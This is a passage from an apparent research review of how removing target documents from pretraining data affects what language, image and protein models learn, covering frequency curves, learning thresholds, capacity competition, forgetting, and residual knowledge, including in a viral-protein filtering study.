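The oldest of the four results concerns single facts instead of whole subjects. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents were relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, for example, a program searched the corpus for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The researchers then grouped the questions by this count and measured how many each model answered correctly. BLOOM-176B, an open language model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

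If the rise was even, each tenfold increase in documents added about 10 percentage points. Going from 10 documents to 100 would then add as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The first step takes 90 more documents and the second takes 9,000, so each added document has, on average, a hundred times as much effect in the first step.

The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents their program selected. A third contained the answer, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest were useless. A count of ten may therefore include only three or four documents that state the fact.

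Questions about rare facts might also be harder in themselves, so Kandpal and colleagues checked how well people answered a similar set of questions with the necessary text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions were not harder in themselves.

A retraining experiment provides stronger evidence that relevant documents cause a model to answer correctly. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web corpus. They chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, removed every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained the model again on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had only a few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either.

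That last result makes it less clear that the curve is steepest near zero. For these questions, the second model is a control trained on no relevant documents, and it did about as well as a model trained on a handful of them. The first few documents apparently taught a model of this size very little. The original comparison could not have shown this, because Kandpal and colleagues left out all questions with no relevant documents, assuming that most of those zero counts were errors.

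Newer work mostly supports the link between frequency and knowledge, with the same weakness at the bottom of the range. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 100 references that a model had produced for scientific papers. It used each one's citation count to estimate how often the model had trained on it. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of this count, with a correlation of 0.75. But the plot leaves out references that scored zero, so it doesn't show how the curve behaves when a model knows nothing.

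*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on factual questions also rose with the logarithm of how often a person or thing appeared in the training data. This held for Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, and for other models with public training data. Accuracy depended too on how often the name used in the question appeared. A count of documents about someone may therefore overstate how well a model can answer questions that use a rare name for them.

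In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. They found that recall quality follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against a combination of the logarithms of model size and topic frequency in the training data. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within a single family. An S-shaped curve is flat at the bottom, where a tenfold increase in text about a topic makes little difference. This agrees with what Kandpal and colleagues found for the rarest facts when they retrained their model.

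Knowledge may grow gradually because each exposure to a fact strengthens the link between the subject and the answer. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) proved that this strengthening happens in a simplified model with a single layer. They also trained a small model on invented facts, some much more common than others. The model learned to complete all of them in their original form, but when the researchers then trained it to answer questions in a new format, it did worse on the rarer facts. However, accuracy over thousands of facts would also rise smoothly if a model learned each fact suddenly but at a different dose.

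### What removing the last 1% is worth

The benefit of removing the last 1% of the target documents is the response at a dose of 1% minus the floor. If the curve is steepest near zero, this benefit can be large or small, depending on the curve's shape at very low doses. The table compares two invented curves, with d as the share of target documents left in. One, 1.1d ÷ (d + 0.1), is almost straight near zero and levels off at high doses. The other is the steep curve from the earlier table of four shapes, which follows the fourth root of d and keeps getting steeper as d approaches zero.

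| Target documents left in | Knowledge retained, almost straight near zero | Knowledge retained, ever steeper towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 84% |
| 10% | 55% | 56% |
| 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% |

The curves are practically the same at a dose of 10%, but at lower doses they lead to different decisions for a developer. On the first curve, a filter with 99.9% recall leaves a model with almost none of the knowledge, so there is little reason to look for the remaining documents. On the second, even a filter with 99.99% recall leaves 10% of the knowledge, so a developer would need to find nearly every document to bring the model close to the floor.

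An experiment whose lowest dose is 10% can't distinguish these curves. Apart from removing all the original unsafe pictures, Friedrich and colleagues never kept fewer than half of them, and Rathi and Radford started from an error rate of 11%. Only the experiment with Spanish stories includes doses of 1% and below, and there the last 1% made a clear difference to the loss. But it used very small models, a repetitive subject and a measure that is very sensitive to the first few examples.

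The image experiment would support a different conclusion if its curve is straight below 0.6%. A filter with 99% recall would reduce the share of unsafe pictures from 1.2% to 0.012%. At the slope measured between 0% and 0.6%, the remaining pictures would add about 0.05 percentage points to the share of unsafe outputs. Removing them would help far less than changing the text encoder, which lowered the floor by seven points.

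Glarou and Jaggi had to discard a fifth of their corpus to reach 99% recall, and catching the last 1% would presumably mean discarding more. It is unclear whether this is worthwhile for hazardous knowledge. Casper and colleagues list as open questions how much data a model needs to learn a dangerous capability and how this changes with the model's size.

The results on trivia questions suggest that the benefit of removing the last documents differs from fact to fact. Suppose that 10,000 documents state a fact and a filter removes 99% of them at random. With the remaining 100, a model like BLOOM-176B would still answer about 35% of such questions correctly, compared with 55% before. Removing those 100 as well could lower accuracy by up to 35 points, compared with 20 points for the first 9,900. If only 100 documents state a fact, the same filter leaves one. A developer might gain almost nothing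 by finding that one, because removing the last few documents about a fact made hardly any difference in the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues.

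## Experiments in which knowledge appears only above a threshold

In some experiments, a model learns almost nothing from a small amount of target text but a great deal from a slightly larger amount. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found the clearest case in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, where they mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. If each fact has its own threshold, a test that covers many different facts can produce a smooth curve, so their result need not contradict the smooth curves from experiments with pictures, Spanish stories and trivia questions.

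### Invented biographies in web text

Each biography gave five facts about an invented person: a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a field of study and an employer. No other text could teach a model these facts, so the researchers knew exactly how much exposure it had to them. Each time a biography came up in training, a program reworded its sentences and shuffled their order. To test a model, the researchers gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it continued with exactly the right words. Guessing at random from the lists of possible answers would give 0.44% accuracy.

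The smaller models had 70 million weights and trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. The table gives the average accuracy over three seeds.

| Biographies' share of the corpus | Exposures per biography (approx.) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 15% | 150 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
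| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

Chance doesn't explain the jump, since accuracy varied between seeds by only about three percentage points above it and by an amount that rounded to zero below it. Models with 410 million weights, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, stayed near zero accuracy up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at a share of 40%. Gu and colleagues saw a similar jump in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, although they could only do short training runs on much smaller sets of biographies.

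Gu and colleagues tested whether models at low shares just needed more training. They kept the share at 20% and trained a small model for 16 times as long, which gave it about 3,000 exposures to each biography, but its accuracy stayed near zero. At a share of 40%, about 400 exposures had been enough for 40% accuracy, so accuracy must depend on more than the number of exposures.

They also measured how much training the small models needed to reach 40% accuracy. At shares above 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. At lower shares, the training needed grew much faster as the share fell. At 25%, it was more than twice the amount predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares. So the threshold may not be strict, and a model below it might still learn after an enormous amount of training, though this makes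 little difference to a developer with a fixed budget.

The jump also appears in the loss on the biographies, so it isn't just a result of marking answers right or wrong. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues found a threshold for a skill. They took a corpus of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of how to calculate the slope of a line. They then trained models on mixtures of this corpus and web text. As the corpus's share of the mixture rose over a narrow range, the models went from failing at slope problems to solving most of them. One model got 60% right after seeing less than 5% of all possible problems, so it must have learned the method.

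Models below the threshold still learned something about the biographies. A model with 410 million weights scored 0.00% when trained without biographies and 0.39%, close to random guessing, when they made up 10% of the training data. It had apparently learned which cities and universities appear in the biographies, but not which people they belonged to. Strictly speaking, a 10% share is therefore above the threshold for general facts about the biographies, though far below the threshold for facts about a particular person.

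### How often each fact appears

These results can apply to filtering, even though any reasonable filter would leave behind far less than a 20% share. The threshold depends on how often each fact appears, and a single fact can be common even when the subject as a whole is rare.

Gu and colleagues showed this by discarding some of the biographies while keeping their share at 20%, so each remaining biography appeared more often. The test still covered all 1.28 million people, so a model trained on a quarter of them could hardly score more than 25%. The last column of the table corrects for this limit. The intervals assume about 100 tokens per biography, which follows from the exposure counts that Gu and colleagues report.

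| People in the training data | Share of the corpus | Tokens between exposures to a biography | Accuracy on people in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 20% | 640 million | 0.4% |
| 1,280,000 | 30% | 430 million | 0.5% |
| 800,000 | 20% | 400 million | 2% |
| 720,000 | 20% | 360 million | 70% |
| 640,000 | 20% | 320 million | 74% |
| 1,280,000 | 40% | 320 million | 80% |
| 320,000 | 20% | 160 million | 93% |

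For this size of model, the threshold is close to one exposure every 400 million tokens. Making each biography about 11% more frequent raised accuracy from 2% to 70%. Two mixtures with the same interval between exposures, 320 million tokens, gave similar accuracies even though one contained twice as many biographies. These may be single runs, since Gu and colleagues could not repeat every experiment with several seeds, but the pattern is consistent across seven runs.

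The number of residual documents is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will learn. If 1,000 residual documents each state a different fact, the model may learn none of them, but if they all state the same ten facts, it may learn all ten. Removing every document about one fact also doesn't make the other facts rarer.

The form of the text also matters. Gu and colleagues trained models on real Wikipedia biographies, then added short lines that gave only a name, a date of birth and an occupation. The biographies and short lines together made up 10% of the training data. When the short lines amounted to a tenth of the original biographies' length, the models learned four times as many facts, and at three tenths they learned about 20 times as many. A filter that misses one long table of data could therefore do more harm than one that misses many pages of prose.

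### Why limited capacity creates a threshold

Gu and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that a model can store at most about two bits of information per weight, or 140 million bits for the smaller models. By a rough count, all the facts about 320,000 people come to about 15 million bits. The biographies would easily have fitted, so a lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation.

Gu and colleagues suggest that the biographies compete with the web text for the model's capacity. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus, and the model can nearly always learn something more from web text. They assume that a fully trained model uses its capacity to make the total loss as low as possible. They compare this to packing a knapsack by choosing the items with the most value for their weight.

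Suppose a fact comes up at a fraction f of the points where the model makes a prediction. Each bit of capacity used to store the fact lowers the loss by one bit whenever the fact comes up, so it lowers the average loss by f bits. If all facts are equally common, each bit used to store them lowers the average loss by the same amount, however many facts the model has already stored.

Web text is different because the most useful patterns come first. The loss on web text usually follows a power law,

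loss = C + A ÷ M^α,

where M is the model's capacity and C, A and α are constants. Adding one more bit of capacity lowers this loss by about αA ÷ M^(α+1), which gets smaller as M grows. Storing the fact lowers the total loss only if it is worth more than using the same capacity for web text. So the fact's frequency must exceed a threshold of about

f = αA ÷ M^(α+1).

This omits a factor for the web text's share of the corpus, which is close to 1 when the facts are a small part of the corpus. The threshold frequency is thus proportional to 1 ÷ M^(α+1), so it falls faster than the capacity grows.

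Accuracy jumped because all the biographies in the main experiment were equally common and so reached the threshold together. It rose steeply rather than going straight to 100% because storing biographies leaves less capacity for web text, which makes the remaining capacity more valuable there. Just above the threshold, only some of the biographies are worth storing. Gu and colleagues proved that an ideal learner stores nothing below one level of capacity and everything above another. They also proved that a model trained only on equally common facts has no threshold, because nothing competes with them.

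To check the formula, they trained models of several sizes on a corpus in which 10,000 biographies made up 1% of the data. This time some biographies were much more common than others, and they divided them into 100 groups by frequency. Each model's threshold was the frequency of the most common group on which its accuracy was below 80%. They estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, so the formula predicts that the threshold is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152.

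The agreement is good for such a simple theory, and this test used a much more realistic share of target text. Evidence from real facts is less precise. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models on questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages, using page views as a proxy for how often each appeared in the training data. The threshold again fell with model size, roughly as a power law, but the slope differed between model families.

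The theory also assumes that each fact has to be stored separately, which is true of random biographies, but facts about a real subject are often related. A model that has learned how one family of viruses spreads may need less capacity to store the same fact about a new member, so the threshold for that fact would probably be lower. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), which builds on this theory, suggests another complication, because in its fitted equations the capacities used for mathematics and for general knowledge grow at different rates as models get larger.

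### Forgetting between exposures

A threshold could also arise because models forget. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training partly trained versions of the open language model OLMo, adding passages about invented people and events to the data. Some passages appeared ten times, about 400 million tokens apart, and others only once. After each exposure, the model gave the right answer a higher probability, which then fell as training continued on other text.

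The gain faded quickly at first, then more slowly. For repeated passages in the larger model, which had 7 billion weights, about a quarter of the gain disappeared with each tenfold increase in training since the last exposure. Rewording the passage each time produced smaller gains, but the model usually forgot them more slowly.

If a fact fades between exposures, more training may not help. Suppose that each exposure adds one unit of strength, and that the model gives the right answer once the strength reaches five units. If half of the strength fades before the next exposure, the total after many exposures is

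1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2,

so the model never learns the fact, even after a million exposures. If only a tenth fades, the total approaches 10 and passes five at the seventh exposure. A small change in the interval between exposures can therefore decide whether the model ever learns the fact.

Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between encounters with a fact at which a model can still learn it the "learnability threshold". By extending their forgetting curves, they estimated that the larger model would lose the whole gain after between 70 billion and a trillion tokens. With batches a sixteenth of the size, so that the model updated its weights after much less text, the estimates fell to between 2 and 9 billion tokens. These are long extrapolations, because in the main experiment they tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens. They warn that the threshold may differ from these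 estimates and vary between types of fact.

Later work confirms that models forget, though estimates of how fast vary. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), a model's advantage on text it had already seen shrank substantially between 1 and 5 billion tokens later. *Hubble* (2025) describes models that trained on some passages 256 times. Their memory of the passages peaked when the repetitions stopped and then declined, and models that saw the passages early in training remembered them less well at the end than models that saw them late.

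Forgetting is easy to miss if only the finished model is examined. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which an OLMo 2 model trained on single copies of documents at different points. Versions of the model saved during training showed that most of the trace left by each document faded. At the end of training, early documents still had about as strong a trace as recent ones, because training changes the weights less and less towards the end and the recent documents had therefore made a weaker impression to begin with.

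Forgetting might explain the result with the biographies. At a share of 20%, the small model was trained on each biography about once every 160 million tokens. If a gain disappears after 2 to 9 billion tokens, only the last 12 to 55 exposures would still have any effect, and 3,000 exposures would be no better than 200. This is only a rough argument, because the estimates come from a model 100 times as large. The effect of batch size is also evidence against this explanation. Chang and colleagues found faster forgetting with smaller batches, but when Gu and colleagues varied the batch size by a factor of four, the results hardly changed, and smaller batches did slightly better at higher shares.

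Capacity explains more of the evidence, since it predicts how the threshold changes with model size. The two explanations may also partly overlap, because if web text competes with a fact for capacity, the fact should fade while the model trains on web text.

### Softer thresholds

The change was more gradual in other experiments with invented facts. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) put biographies of 20,000 people into a billion tokens of text, making up 7.2% of it. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. A model with about 42 million weights rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and its accuracy rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. Ten exposures in a billion tokens is one every 100 million, close to the frequency at which the 70-million-weight models of Gu and colleagues began to learn. This could be a coincidence, because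 the training runs differed greatly in length.

Lu and Zhang were mainly interested in training with less precise arithmetic, which is cheaper. With four-bit numbers, the model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same accuracy, while its loss on ordinary text was only 2% higher. A developer therefore can't assume that a threshold measured with one training method holds for another, even if the two methods produce models that seem almost equally good.

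*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports no threshold. In models with 360 million weights trained on invented facts, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The multiple-choice format may explain part of the difference from experiments that found a threshold, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

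A model's answers can also change sharply while its weights change gradually. Ghosal and colleagues proved that their simplified one-layer model can store every fact and still get some questions wrong if it relies too little on the name in the question. It fails first on the most weakly stored facts. Smith and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their S-shaped curve. A topic that comes up more often produces a stronger signal in the model, and a smaller model has more background noise because more topics share the same weights. Recall improves steeply, but not all at once, as the signal rises above the noise.

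In natural text, how often a fact appears only partly determines whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) describes models trained on documents in which the researchers had marked every mention of each person or thing. The models did better on common facts overall, but they learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times. The point in training when a fact first appeared and the names the text used for its subject may have made a difference.

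### Imitation thresholds in image models

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar threshold in image generators. They investigated how many pictures of a person, or in an artist's style, a model needs to train on before it can produce a recognisable imitation. Training a new model for each number of pictures would have cost millions of dollars, so they used three versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data is public, and compared people and artists who appear in that data with different frequencies.

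The researchers generated 1,000 pictures for each name in four sets of 400 people or artists, and used a program to measure how closely the results resembled the training pictures. They then sorted the names by frequency and used a statistical method to find the point where the resemblance jumped.

| | Versions 1.1 and 1.5 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
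| Classical artists | 112 | 185 |
| Modern artists | 198 | 241 |

The numbers are counts of training pictures. For celebrities in the older versions, the threshold of 364 pictures out of 2.3 billion is about one in 6 million, so an imitation threshold can be a very small share of the data. When 15 people rated pictures of 40 celebrities, their judgements of who was recognisable agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time.

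This is weaker evidence for a sharp threshold than the biographies are. The statistical method is designed to detect a jump and can produce one even where the resemblance rises gradually. The comparison also assumes that celebrities with few pictures differ from those with many only in the number of pictures. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of assumption may not always hold. Politicians had a lower threshold than celebrities, perhaps because they more often appeared alone in their pictures.

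One apparent exception to the threshold came from undercounting. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 pictures, well below the threshold, yet the model imitated her well. Many captions used an earlier spelling of her name, Thandie, and including those raised her count to 12,349. Most of the other exceptions below the threshold had the same cause. A developer could likewise conclude that a fact is too rare to be learned when the filter and the count have both missed the same documents.

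Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, trained small image generators on pictures of two overlapping coloured shapes. They made one colour or shape progressively rarer while keeping the total number of pictures the same. The models' ability to produce that colour or shape rose quickly once the number of pictures containing it passed a low threshold, which was similar for different colours and shapes. When prompts no longer worked, the researchers could often still get the right picture by steering, which means adding a suitable set of numbers to the model's internal calculations. A threshold found with prompts may therefore be higher than the number of pictures at which the model starts to learn. However, the researchers needed example pictures of the target to work out what to add, so some of the information may have come from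 the examples.

### How many thresholds add up to a smooth curve

Gu and colleagues caution that the jump they found may be less visible in real data, which is more varied than the similar biographies they used. Wikipedia, for example, contains simple facts but also scientific theories, which are harder to learn and may have different thresholds. Gu and colleagues still expect each fact to have a threshold. A short calculation shows how such thresholds can combine into a smooth curve.

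Suppose a model knows a fact if the number of documents stating it is above the fact's threshold. In any subject, a few facts appear in many documents and most appear in few. A power law often describes this distribution well, so assume that the share of facts stated by more than x documents is proportional to 1 ÷ x^a. The larger a is, the fewer facts are much more common than the rest.

Now a filter removes documents at random and leaves a fraction d of them. A fact that x documents stated before is left with about dx. If the threshold is T documents, the model still knows the fact when dx is greater than T, which is the same as

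x > T ÷ d.

The share of facts for which this is true is proportional to 1 ÷ (T ÷ d)^a, and therefore to d^a. If d₀ is the smallest fraction at which the model still knows every fact, then for any smaller fraction

share of facts known = (d ÷ d₀)^a.

Even if the thresholds vary from fact to fact, the share still falls as d^a once d is small enough, provided the thresholds are unrelated to how common the facts are. The table shows the result when the model knows every fact at d = 0.1.

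| Target documents left in | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

In this calculation, the model either knows a fact or doesn't, yet the total it knows falls smoothly. Below 10%, the curve is a straight line when a = 1, steepest near zero when a is smaller, and flatter towards zero when a is larger. If the rarest facts are only just above their thresholds before filtering, a = 0.25 gives the steep curve in the earlier table of four shapes.

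Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used the same idea to explain why a model's loss falls smoothly as models and corpora grow. They proposed that models learn knowledge and skills in separate pieces, starting with the most frequently used. If the frequencies follow a power law, the total loss does too. They confirmed this on artificial data and found tentative support in language models. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) combines this idea with competition for capacity. It assumes that different fields share their most common knowledge and differ mainly in their rare, specialised knowledge.

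The gradual results on trivia questions are also consistent with thresholds. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in relevant documents, which would happen if a tenth of the facts had thresholds between 10 and 100 documents, another tenth between 100 and 1,000, and so on. This doesn't prove that thresholds exist, because the curve could look the same if accuracy on each fact changed gradually. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers have to track single facts, or groups of equally common ones, as Gu and colleagues did.

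If single facts do have thresholds, a model retains the most repeated facts longest as more data is filtered out. In the example with a = 1, the model loses the rarest facts when 10% of the documents remain, but it retains a fact with 1,000 times as many documents and the same threshold until only 0.01% remain. A filtered model would therefore tend to keep what every textbook repeats and lose obscure details. This may be useful for hazardous subjects, if the dangerous part lies in details that few documents contain.

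A subject as a whole also has a threshold in this calculation, because the number of facts is limited. The threshold is the point at which the model loses the most common fact. With 10,000 facts and a = 1, the most common fact typically has about 10,000 times as many documents as the rarest, so the model would retain at least one fact about the subject until only about 0.001% of the target documents remained, or about 40 of the 4 million in the earlier example.

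All of this assumes the filter removes documents at random. If it misses every copy of one page, the facts on that page stay as common as before.

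## What models know when no target documents remain

No filter can lower a model's score below the floor, which is the score of a model trained on no target documents. Part of a measured floor comes from lucky guesses and target documents that the filter missed. The rest comes from permitted documents, because a model can learn about a subject from related text, infer some of it from general knowledge, or combine separate facts.

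### Facts that survive the removal of their sentences

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tried to remove individual facts from English Wikipedia. They trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens and tested it on facts such as people's birthplaces and countries' capitals. To pass on a fact, the model had to rank the right answer above all the alternatives in each of three phrasings. Guessing would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. The model passed on 20.5% of the 3,221 facts that the corpus supported, or about 660. The researchers then removed every sentence that named both halves of one of these facts, such as Warsaw and Poland, as well as sentences that named only one half, unless that name was very common. They trained a second model on the remaining text.

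Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. The second model lost 261 of the 660 facts but still knew about 400 whose sentences the researchers had removed. It also got about 160 facts right that the first model had got wrong. Removing sentences can cause such gains by weakening a wrong answer, as when removing sentences about Warsaw makes it a weaker competitor to Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance may account for some of the changes in both directions, because the researchers trained each model only once.

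Facts survive filtering partly because a text can spread them over several sentences, naming a country in one and its capital in the next. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an English model trained further on Persian text. The model scored 30.1% on one measure of factual recall when the researchers removed only the Persian sentences that named both the subject and the object of a fact, and 24.4% when they removed every sentence that named the subject.

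In *Rewriting History* (2025), removing whole documents relevant to a fact made models less likely to learn it but did not always prevent them. The search may have missed some relevant text, but a model can also guess correctly without any. If most of the composers in a corpus were born in Vienna, Vienna is a good guess for a composer the model has never encountered, and a Polish surname is a clue to where someone was born. Sindlinger and colleagues estimated which training sentences had most influenced their Wikipedia model's answers. Among the top ten sentences for each question, 19% named both halves of the fact, while 66% named just one.

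### Learning from related text

Grammar provides the clearest evidence that models learn from related text, because researchers can write exact rules for finding the sentences that contain a construction. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus. Their models still learned that such phrases are acceptable, helped by related constructions that remained.

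Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical pattern without containing it. They trained small models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 patterns by checking whether they gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. For each pattern, they estimated how much every training sentence had contributed to the model's preferences. They set aside the sentences that contained the pattern, removed the 60,000 most influential of the others, and trained the models again. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than it did when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The fall was larger for all 15 patterns and with all five sets of initial weights.

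For the five patterns with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them did less harm than removing the 60,000 indirect sentences. The comparison is uneven because the researchers chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence. But *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) also found that removing direct examples had limited effects that varied by pattern and model type.

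Accuracy can also fall to chance when no target documents remain. Sindlinger and colleagues tested four grammatical patterns that depend on particular words or rare types of sentence. One was the rule that allows "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". Their largest model got 86% of these pairs right when trained on the full corpus and 54% when trained without the sentences that followed the rule, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on two other patterns also fell to chance or below. The fourth pattern was the exception. Models learn it easily, and the researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples. How much a model can learn without target documents therefore depends on how closely the subject is tied to the remaining text.

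### Inference from scattered hints

A model may also work out a fact that no document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. Models trained only on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could write a definition of the function f.

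This is a worry for anyone who censors a corpus, but the experiments made inference fairly easy. The model had already learned about Paris and only had to connect it to the unnamed city, and the further training consisted of hints about that city's identity. In ordinary pretraining, the hints would be rare and mixed with billions of unrelated sentences. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) cites evidence that models struggle to combine two facts from different paragraphs of the training data.

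A filtered model can still recognize a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Yet a simple classifier using the models' internal activations could tell medical words from other words almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's. The classifier was poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models had mostly learned to separate words they had trained on from words they hadn't. That would be enough to teach a model to refuse medical questions, but not to answer them.

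### Why the curve needs a control

In the Persian experiment, the control was the English model before its Persian training, which scored 24.1%. The filtered model scored 24.4%, only 0.3 percentage points higher, which suggests that the remaining Persian text taught it almost nothing about these facts. Further filtering of that text would not have removed the 24.1%, because the model already scored that before the Persian training.

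Measuring from chance can lead to the same mistake. Suppose an unfiltered baseline gets 50% on a four-option test, a filtered model gets 34% and a zero-dose control gets 32%. The filtered model seems to retain 9 ÷ 25 = 36% of the knowledge if the developer measures from the 25% expected from guessing, but it retains 2 ÷ 18 = 11% when measured from the control. A developer who relies on the first figure might spend a lot of money looking for missed documents when most of the filtered model's score above chance comes from text they chose to keep.

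The control is used to evaluate the filter, though, so a low result doesn't mean the model has learned little about the subject. If the control scores 45% on the same test, even a perfect filter removes only a fifth of the margin above chance. The developer would then have to widen the definition of a target document or accept that the model will learn much of the subject.

### Viral proteins and their relatives

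In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference a wider definition makes. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in these strings. Knowledge of viral proteins could help someone design a dangerous virus, so some developers leave them out of the training data.

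The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on a public database of about 50 million sequences. They built four filtered corpora, each leaving out everything the narrower filters remove and more.

| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins of virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins of virus families that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | 130,503 | 0.26% |
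| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The close relatives are non-viral proteins in which at least 30% of the letters match a viral protein over most of its length. They outnumber the viral proteins by more than four to one. Maiwald and colleagues don't explain why they removed these relatives, but it was probably because proteins with a common origin have similar sequences, so a model can learn about one from the other. Retroviruses, for example, copy their genes into their hosts' DNA, so animals carry many proteins that descend from viral ones.

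In the largest model, removing all viral proteins raised the loss on viral sequences by 0.173, and removing their relatives as well raised it by another 0.086. The model trained with the relatives but no viral proteins therefore had a third of the knowledge if the model without relatives is the zero-dose control, and none, by definition, if it is itself the control. The choice of control made hardly any difference in the two smallest models, which learned little about viral proteins from any corpus. The loss on non-viral proteins barely changed, so a general decline from losing 1.9 million more sequences doesn't explain the second increase.

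Each wider filter removes different kinds of protein, not more of the same kind, so these corpora don't form an ordinary dose series. No model was trained on a corpus that kept a small random share of the viral proteins. The widest filter removes 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but in models with 650 million weights it increased the loss on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much. This is mainly because the narrowest filter already removes the proteins that matter most to the test.

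The researchers also tested whether models could predict the effects of mutations. Laboratories had measured how well many altered versions of a protein work, and each model ranked the same versions by the probability it assigned them. The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation on 31 viral experiments rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when the corpus contained no viral proteins. On 186 non-viral experiments, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

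The gain of 0.071 means that the floor rises. The filtered models had no viral proteins to learn from, so they must have got better at viral mutations by learning more about other proteins. Their improvement was 36% as large as that of the unfiltered models, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 13% to 60%. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and corpus, so they couldn't measure how much of the difference was due to chance in training.

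A third test, of how well models predict which parts of a folded protein touch each other, gave a similar result. Removing all viral proteins lowered the largest model's precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and raised it on non-viral proteins by 0.6. Filtering selectively reduced performance on viral proteins in all three tests, but the filtered models kept some ability with them.

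### Most of the loss came from one family

Among viral families with at least 20 test sequences, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in the largest model's loss on viral proteins. Retroviridae was also the family that the unfiltered model predicted best. In the larger models, filtering generally worsened predictions more for families that the unfiltered model predicted well, because filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned.

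The test set exaggerates how concentrated the loss is in Retroviridae. This family supplied 926 of the 5,161 viral test sequences (18%), but only about 3% of the viral sequences that the filter removed. Even so, its share of the loss is far larger than its share of the test set.

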